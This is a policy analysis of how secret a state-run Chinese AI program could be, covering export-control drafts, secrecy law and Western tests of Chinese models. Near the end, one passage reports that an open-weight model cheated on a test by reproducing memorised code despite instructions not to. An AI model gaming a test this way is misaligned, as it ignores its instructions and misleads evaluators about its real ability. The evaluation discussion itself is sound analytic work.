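# Secrecy in a state-run Chinese AI program and what outsiders would lose sight of

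## What a closed Chinese AI program would be, and what outsiders can see now

China's most capable AI comes mostly from private companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Several of them publish models that anyone can download, along with reports on how they built them. In a closed program, the state would direct the work and classify the models, the methods and perhaps the names of the staff. No public evidence shows that such a program exists, so what foreigners would lose sight of is a hypothetical question, but it already affects American policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes a lasting worry that China holds some secret advantage that tests of its models fail to show.

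An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the system does its tasks well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but most writers use the term to mean a system that performs as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

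### Mobilization and secrecy

A mobilized program is AI development that the state directs as a national priority, assigning companies, chips and researchers to it. The Chinese term for concentrating national resources on one goal under central direction is *juguo tizhi*, the whole-nation system. Its model is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's nuclear, missile and satellite program. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that the program was so secret that some of its researchers could not speak about their experiences until decades later. Xi Jinping still praises the method. At a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, he urged his audience to make full use of China's ability to pool resources for major undertakings, according to Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting.

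Mobilization and secrecy can occur separately. Beijing published its 2017 national AI plan, which drew ministries, research institutes, local governments and private firms into one effort, as *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes. A ministry could also run a small classified laboratory without involving the big companies. The hard case for outsiders is a program that is both mobilized and secret. A covert project goes further, because the state also hides from other states where the work is happening, or that it is happening at all.

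Discussions of what might push Beijing into such a program often name an American crash program. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its leading recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Energy Secretary Chris Wright has drawn the same parallel, according to an essay in The National Interest (2025) that calls the analogy a misreading of history. Chinese leaders would see a declared American program as a sign that Washington considers AGI decisive for national power, and it would strengthen those in Beijing who already want to take the work out of private hands. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had threadbare evidence for its call. If he is right, an American program could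 prompt China to start the very program the United States meant to beat.

Computer chips offer a partial precedent. In congressional testimony, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution traced China's "Manhattan Project-like" drive for chip self-sufficiency to American export controls, which turned an older industrial policy into a whole-of-nation effort (Chan 2026). But those controls took away something Chinese firms needed, whereas an American laboratory project would push China to respond only out of fear. Beijing might also close the work for its own reasons. For example, ChinaTalk's writers imagine a Chinese model so good at finding software flaws that the security services refuse to allow its release.

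### The public evidence in late 2026

Most specialists who have looked for a state-run race to AGI have not found one. The Wire China saw no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

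The main dissent is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It cites official plans that link frontier models to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and argues that state institutions, elite laboratories and firms are already working together under a "new national system". This evidence of intent deserves weight, but it is weaker evidence of a program, because a stated ambition is easily mistaken for an achievement, as Qian complains of much writing on China. It is not evidence of a classified program, since Beijing set out these goals in public.

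The state has plainly gained a stronger financial hold on the companies. DeepSeek closed a funding round of more than $7 billion in June 2026, The Information reported. The Next Web had earlier reported, in *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, that a state investment fund was leading the round, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as partly state-owned. State-backed funds have also bought into Moonshot, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi created in 2023 to marshal scientists, laboratories and firms, sits above the companies. It publishes neither its budgets nor its plans, according to *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes). All this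 gives Beijing the means to assemble a mobilized program quickly, but it does not show that Beijing has done so. DeepSeek and Zhipu still pursue AGI openly as companies, and Zhipu plans to pay for the work with the proceeds of a stock listing, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

How much should the silence count for? Suppose an analyst starts with a probability *p* that a secret program exists, and believes that such a program would by now have left some public trace with probability *q*. If no trace has appeared, the analyst's new probability should be

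*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p*, the probability of a secret program before considering public silence, is 10 percent. If *q*, the chance that outsiders would have noticed such a program, is 90 percent, silence lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on *q*, which varies with the kind of program. A program that absorbed DeepSeek and Moonshot would stop famous releases and remove well-known researchers from public view, and somebody would notice. A few hundred people in a military institute, using chips bought through an ordinary cloud company, might leave nothing for reporters to find. Public silence is therefore good evidence that the leading firms have not been fully mobilized so far, but it is poor evidence against a small secret effort and almost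 no evidence about what will happen next year.

Governments also know more than the public record shows. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to its November report on Chinese models. And some planners will care more about the remaining few percent than about the likely case. Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous possibility that the evidence does not rule out, so a low *q* encourages it.

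### Five channels

Outsiders want to know what Chinese systems can do (capability), how developers built them (method), what the developers and the state want (intent) and how large the effort is (scale). They have five channels of information, none of which covers all four.

Downloadable weights give the best evidence of capability. Foreign testers can run the model on their own machines, as often as they like, without the developer watching. The files also reveal the model's size and internal design, which are part of the method, but not its training data. Analysts use these tests to estimate the capability lag, which is how many months earlier the leading country had a model as capable as the follower's best known model. Chan puts it at several months or more. This measure can miss better models that a developer may be keeping in-house.

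The developer controls a release until publication, but nobody can recall the copies afterward. Sources disagree about how far the state drives these releases. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. Laboratory leaders told Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society contributor, that they felt no government pressure to close their weights, and he judges their openness to be more commercial than political. The answer affects how easily the releases could stop. If they serve a state strategy, they end when the strategy changes, but if commerce drives them, Beijing would have to overrule companies that earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

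**Paid access** means sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. It also reveals capability, but the company can log the tests, refuse certain questions, replace the model overnight or close the account. Testers learn little about how the model was made, and because they see only its answers, they cannot be sure they are testing the same system that other customers get.

**Papers** are the main source on methods. DeepSeek published a technique that reduces the computing and memory needed to handle long texts, and Z.ai then adopted it, so outsiders could follow the idea from one laboratory to another. Government documents give evidence of intent. The Washington Times (2025) reported that William Hannas, a specialist in Chinese AI, counted funding items in official plans for 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of government AGI spending may go to alternative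 approaches such as brain-inspired AI. He added that nobody knows the exact sums. Authors and their employers decide what to publish, but the state can overrule both. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes trust-based agreements on AI as worthless without open scientific literature.

**People** can tell outsiders what nobody writes down: intent, morale, and which official plans the engineers take seriously. Some of this comes through Track II contact, unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries, some of whom have links to their governments. The speaker, the employer and the state can each end the conversation. When a USCC delegation went to China in July 2026, its first visit in seven years, it could not get many of the meetings it wanted, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026),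 a report on a Chinese news site. The analyst Denis Simon explained there that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, and so sees risk and little gain in letting executives speak to it frankly. Even candid people may not know what is planned. The leaders who told Graylin there was no pressure to close did so in the same month that the press reported that officials were discussing export limits. He could not tell whether the laboratories were uninformed, the officials were divided, or the planned limits were narrow.

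**Physical traces** (chips, buildings, power lines) are evidence of a program's scale. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Analysts estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually used, and the training time. To add up different types of chips, they convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. A hundred thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

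ChinaTalk points out that satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how hard they run, and that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total. If the chip count could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the chips run at anywhere from 20 to 40 percent of full speed, the highest estimate of the computing power in use is eight times the lowest.

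The builder controls much of this evidence but cannot suppress all of it, because other states have national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, for watching a country without its consent. Some of the evidence is also outside China. Graylin found that frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that Chinese firms reach through offshore partners, and foreign landlords and suppliers there keep records. Buckley and Barnes report that a new American rule will require these offshore data centres to obtain licences before they sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. If the rule drives training back into China, outsiders will lose some of this evidence. That would matter for any agreement on limits, which would begin with a baseline declaration, a party's first list of its sites and equipment, for inspectors to check against later.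 Without independent physical evidence, nobody could tell whether the list was complete.

### Three kinds of closing

A report that a Chinese model "has gone closed" can mean three different things. A company may keep its weights private to sell access, which is the reason laboratory leaders gave Graylin for Alibaba's closed models. The state may require a licence before a model goes abroad, which Chinese authorities were reportedly considering in 2026. Or the state may classify the work itself.

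Imagine that a Beijing company finishes a frontier model and names it Heron. The table follows Heron through each case.

| Channel | Company withholds Heron for profit | State licenses Heron's export | State classifies Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not published | Not published | Secret |
| Paid access | Anyone who pays | Customers in China, and foreigners with a licence | Approved state users |
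| Papers | Test scores, few details of method | General methods, perhaps after official review | None on Heron |
| People | Talk within company confidentiality | Talk more warily | Silent, and perhaps unable to travel |
| Physical traces | Visible, and advertised to investors | Visible | Partly visible, purpose unclear |

Export licensing would probably end open weights even if no rule mentioned them, because a licence covers a particular buyer and anyone can download open weights. Foreigners would still know roughly how capable Heron is, because thousands of Chinese customers would use it and compare it publicly with its rivals. Classification would remove those customers, leaving foreigners with no evidence of capability that the state does not control.

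The company might still appear to be open. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, Zhipu gives its real model to ministries and the military while it sells a weakened version to the public and continues to publish research. If the same happened with Heron, all five channels would still seem open. Foreign testers would download the public version and measure it correctly, but the capability lag they calculated would apply only to that version. Four ChinaTalk staff members put the odds that Beijing would withhold its first model of that class at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent.

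Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, also named the main obstacle, which is that China has few star AI researchers. They know one another, and many have worked overseas. A secret program would need these same people, so she expects the state would sooner absorb part of an existing company than build a hidden laboratory from scratch. If the researchers stopped answering messages, colleagues abroad might notice well before satellite analysts could tell what a new building was for.

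## Laws and reported measures that restrict disclosure

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing with leading AI companies how to limit foreign access to their best models. According to The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the meetings, along with officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. One source said officials had also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Neither the government bodies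 nor the companies responded to Reuters.

Later events support the main point. In October the ministry published draft export rules for AI. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays what Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, then wrote: officials had begun work on the rules in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. Lawyers quoted there had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and found that it now included several company requests. The October draft does not include the ideas about leaks and start-up funding, which rest on a single source.

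Chinese lawyers had already discussed such rules. In May, a court under the Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Developers of basic open technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. This was one professor's suggestion, but the October draft follows a similar logic.

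### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to China's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The catalogue has been in use since 2001 and has served political ends before. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

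The new draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* repeats this. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the revision is more than routine maintenance because it targets industries where China has a growing edge.

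The entry on the "core technologies" of large models matters most for open-weight models. It covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for more efficient training and use. A model falls under the entry if it crosses any one of three thresholds.

The first threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute. According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese companies remain below the threshold for now because they are short of chips. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would pass it in about 29 days.

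The second threshold is 2 trillion parameters, and Chinese companies have already crossed it. ChinaTalk counts four such models since mid-2024, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A model can be this large and still need little training compute if it uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token (a fragment of text). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

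6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens).

One of the four models is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By the usual naming convention, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. A limit on compute alone would therefore miss the largest Chinese models. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models still have fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed that.

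A developer could try to stay just below 2 trillion, but the third threshold could still apply. It covers any model with "world-leading" capability, meaning one ranked in the global top ten at the time of export. The ranking may be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls from users, so a small, cheap model could qualify by being popular. The draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings often differ, so officials would have wide discretion over which models need a licence.

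Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would ban the export of models that a company offers as a service after training them on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", a broader category of information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this can apply even if the data never leaves China, so a company that sends only the weights abroad may still be exporting a controlled technology. The draft makes exceptions if the data is lawfully public, or if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material and the company meets several safety conditions.

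The bans also cover high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, and AI tools that write malicious code able to attack such systems. The Commerce Ministry said these controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The ban on defence agents is the part of the draft most relevant to a classified program, but it is weak evidence that one exists. Officials can ban the export of something nobody has built yet, and a company could still sell such an agent openly to customers inside China.

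### What the draft would leave open

The exemptions are broad. The ministry does not treat foreign customers' use of a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send questions to the model) as an export. In its published answers to reporters, the ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop. Putting the full model on servers abroad counts as an export even if the Chinese company owns them, but the company could then get an automatic licence.

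Technology that is already public is also exempt. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) confirms that this exemption applies to every AI entry, whether the technology became public through open release or an academic paper. The new rules therefore don't cover Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

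The draft's most important provision for future models is an automatic licence for open-source release. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would also get automatic licences. Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes the ministry's promise that companies will in most cases be able to export as soon as they report. These terms suggest that Beijing was not trying to end open release this autumn.

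Still, an automatic licence is a form of permission, and the ministry could withdraw it without a new law. Akin reads the automatic licence as covering only restricted technologies, so a model that fell under one of the bans would not qualify. The ministry has not yet published the detailed procedure. As the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

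Without the automatic route, open release would fit the licensing system badly, because each licence is tied to a particular buyer and contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure. Before serious negotiations begin, the exporter applies to the local commerce bureau, which reviews the application with its science counterpart within 30 working days. If they approve, the exporter signs a contract with the foreign buyer and applies for the licence, which takes up to 15 more working days, so official review of a single sale can take up to nine working weeks.

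### What is already in force

The draft does not appear to have become law by early December. Comments closed on 15 November, and a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article dated 3 December still calls the text a consultation draft. However, the article describes the comment period as still open, so it was probably written before 15 November. No final catalogue is publicly known to have followed, but one could come at any time.

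One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register with the ministry. This applies to selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign company take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

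Registration does not require approval. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October, less than a week after the rule took effect, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian is a state media account with an interest in reassuring foreign users, but a false claim about a public release would be easy to expose. So far, then, the duty has not delayed those two companies much, though it does give officials advance notice. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, for what purpose, and the technology's secrecy grade. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source release.

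The ministry can also use the Export Control Law, which governs goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. On 30 November it used this law to require licences for certain legged robots, along with their operating software and systems for training their models. HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026) gives the starting date as 29 December. If officials judged that a large model had military uses, they could presumably require a licence for it under this law instead of waiting for the technology catalogue, although nobody has reported a plan to do so.

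### The State Secrets Law

Export rules control what may leave China, but to keep a model from most people inside the country as well, the state would turn to the Law on Guarding State Secrets. The legislature revised this law in February 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 May that year. The law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that an authority has designated through the legal procedure, and that only a limited group of people may know for a limited time. It lists science and technology among the fields covered. Secrecy normally lasts at most 30 years for matters graded top secret, 20 for secret and 10 for confidential.

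A private company can't normally classify its own work. Central and provincial state bodies can classify material at all three grades and authorise other organisations to do the same, while city-level bodies can do both at the two lower grades. Within each organisation, the head or someone the head appoints is responsible for classification decisions. An organisation that produces secret material but lacks the power to classify it must first protect the material, then ask an authority that has that power to decide.

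Separate 2015 rules on scientific secrets allow officials to classify a technology if its leak would weaken China's international competitiveness in science. A leading AI model could easily meet that test. The rules exclude anything already public in China or abroad, so officials would have to classify a model before its developer published it.

The 2024 revision also added a category called work secrets. These are matters that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in the course of its duties. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would do some harm. The holder must protect them, and the law leaves the details to a separate regulation. A government could use this category to restrict disclosure without formally classifying information. Notes of the July meetings or the results of an official test of a model might qualify. A private laboratory's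 own research would not become a work secret just because the laboratory wanted to hide it from competitors.

A company that takes on classified business acquires a set of duties:

- It must have staff and systems capable of protecting secrets, and for some work, including weapons research, it needs a formal qualification that officials grant after a review.
- It must sign a confidentiality agreement with the state body that hires it.
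- Its staff in classified posts go through vetting and training and sign a written undertaking, and they face controls on foreign travel and on new jobs that last for a time after they leave.

Internet companies must also stop the spread of leaked secrets, keep the records and report the leak. These duties would presumably apply to a Chinese website that hosts model files.

Beijing does not publish a list of the technologies it has classified. Chinese law gives officials the power to keep an AI model secret and outlines how they would do it, but outsiders cannot tell from the legal texts whether officials have already used that power.

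### One model, from free release to classification

Suppose Heron, the imaginary frontier model from a Beijing company, has 3 trillion parameters and was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and no sensitive data. It would be under the compute threshold but over the size threshold.

1. **Free release (the position until 16 October 2026).** The export catalogue had no entry for large models as such. The company could upload Heron's weights as Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's in July.

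2. **Registration (in force).** Under Announcement No. 48, the company registers before it licenses Heron for use abroad. The listed cases do not mention open release by name, but the reported registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that companies treat it as included.

3. **Automatic licence (draft).** A final notice from the two ministries puts the new entries into the catalogue. Heron now needs a licence because of its size, and the company gets one automatically for open release.

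4. **Individual licence (inference).** The Commerce Ministry removes open release from the list of conveniences, perhaps only for models in the global top ten. It can do this in the final catalogue or in a later notice. Officials now review Heron and may refuse. Foreigners can still pay to use it as a service.

5. **Export ban (inference).** The ministries revise the catalogue again and move models like Heron from the restricted list to the prohibited one. Paid access might end here too, since the ministry's exemption for services refers only to restricted models. If Heron turned out to be very good at writing attack code, officials might argue that the ban in the present draft already covered it.

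6. **Classification (inference).** A state body with the necessary power designates Heron's weights and methods a state secret, sets the grade and the term, and decides who may know. Most likely a ministry or the military would first have hired the company and signed a confidentiality agreement with it.

The sixth step does not depend on the fourth or fifth. Officials could go straight from a registration form to a classification order, and the form would reach them while Heron was still unpublished. Foreigners would also have less warning than they would of a change to the catalogue, which the ministries would publish and companies and law firms would discuss within days. A classification order needs no public notice. The first sign might be that an expected model never came out, which also happens when a training run fails or a company changes its business plan.

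### Signs in both directions

After the Reuters report, Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, named two signs to watch for in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. A laboratory that used to publish its best model might release one only in closed form, or open models might arrive with limits the government had required. By November, something resembling each had happened. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker cyberattack abilities. Tencent removed some of these functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

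Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of state pressure because the company has alternated between open and closed releases all year. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed. On 19 July the company promised to open Qwen 3.8, and it did, while asking outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a January dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income from paid access. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it earns money when customers have to come to it for access. The October draft would not explain the November decision either, because it promises automatic licences for the kind of release that Alibaba decided against.

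The draft is a better explanation for the missing cyber abilities. It would ban the export of AI attack tools, with no automatic licence, so a company that wants to keep publishing has good reason to remove those abilities. But companies also have their own reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm in cyberspace and biology. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

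Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July is the best-known sign of openness, but he could keep every promise in it and still withhold China's most capable models. He called on the world to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some commentators took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but two close readings suggest otherwise. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the second of Xi's four points was about security and control, and that he closed by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The Strategist traces the four-character slogan for "open source and openness" to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models, and found the state press using it in March for chip designs. The chair's statement from the same conference also leaves room for closed models,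 since it includes a request that governments respect companies' own choices.

Kimi K3 is stronger evidence. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The release came after the ministry's meetings with the companies, and the model exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter threshold that officials would propose in October. By letting the release go ahead, Beijing gave up any chance of controlling that model. Webster concludes that officials did not see its open release as an unacceptable risk. That inference is fair for a model at that level, but foreigners can learn little from it about how officials would treat a much stronger one.

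### Whether Beijing will end open release

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that openness brings the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to give up, The Strategist reports. Cheung and Wang make the fullest case for this view. China is short of computing power; DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it had 5 percent of what the United States has. When Chinese companies publish models, developers around the world improve them for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the published models, and developing countries that build on them may come to accept Chinese technical standards. Washington currently has no legal way to control weights that are already public. Chinese companies can also have a commercial reason to publish. A director at Zhipu said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's paid service, so Zhipu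 had to publish its models to enter that market at all.

Cheung and Wang also argue that openness helps Chinese security, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model on their own machines with classified data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a ministry can use the weights without foreigners having them too. The state could order a company to hand over its model privately, and could give domestic chipmakers a copy under a confidentiality agreement. Beijing's losses from closing its models would be foreign users, foreign developers and the goodwill that comes with them.

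The counterargument is that these gains depend on the model being useful but not decisive. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, says in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China will have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little today, because most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. That argument fails once a Chinese company builds something the Americans do not have. If officials believed a model could break into foreign military networks or greatly speed up the development of its own successors, they would not release its weights to gain downloads in Africa and Latin America.

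Webster accepts that such a point exists but expects it to come later than many people think. He doubts that fear of dissidents will cause it, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely. Cyber risk might, although an attacker needs skilled people and a lot of computing power as well as a good model. Even then, officials could choose a milder remedy, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and the November releases suggest that companies are already trying this. If the leading American models are about six months ahead, the Americans will probably encounter a new danger first, giving Beijing some time to decide whether to stop Chinese companies from publishing.

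On the evidence so far, the case for continued openness is convincing for ordinary models but not for a decisive one. A tiered system like Chen Bing's could accommodate both, with most Chinese models staying free to download while the state keeps a few of the top ones for itself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the industry should walk on "two legs", open and closed. China is therefore most likely to close only some of its models, beginning with those that foreigners most want to see.

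## Tests of released models and what they could no longer show

Most of what Western governments have published about the capability of Chinese models comes from downloading and testing them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and publish what it finds. The first results came in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks given to every model). In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

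### From test scores to months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro solved, next to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Task | Test set | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
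|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
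| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning puzzles | Private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrows a method from the study of school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

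1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five fields equal weight.

It then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

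In the last step, CAISI converts points into a lag in months. It plots each country's frontier models by release date and fits a straight line through each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

### The private test sets

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes mainly from their choice of tests. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5. Three of those six are mathematics tests on which every model in the table scores above 90 percent, so they barely distinguish strong models. On the other three benchmarks (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points.

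One objection is that much of the measured lag rests on tasks outsiders can't inspect. CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench when it released the results, so DeepSeek couldn't check whether the tasks were fair or the grading correct. The agency also answers to politicians who want a particular result. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

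The argument for keeping tests private is that once tasks and solutions are on the internet, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. The security firm Irregular found this when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, even though the testers had told the model not to reproduce code from memory.

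CAISI chose its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the poor results elsewhere. The widest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the secrecy of the tasks cannot fully explain the poor results. That score is less certain, though, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles. The private tests seem worth keeping, but the 8-month figure would be more persuasive if another country's institute could run them too.

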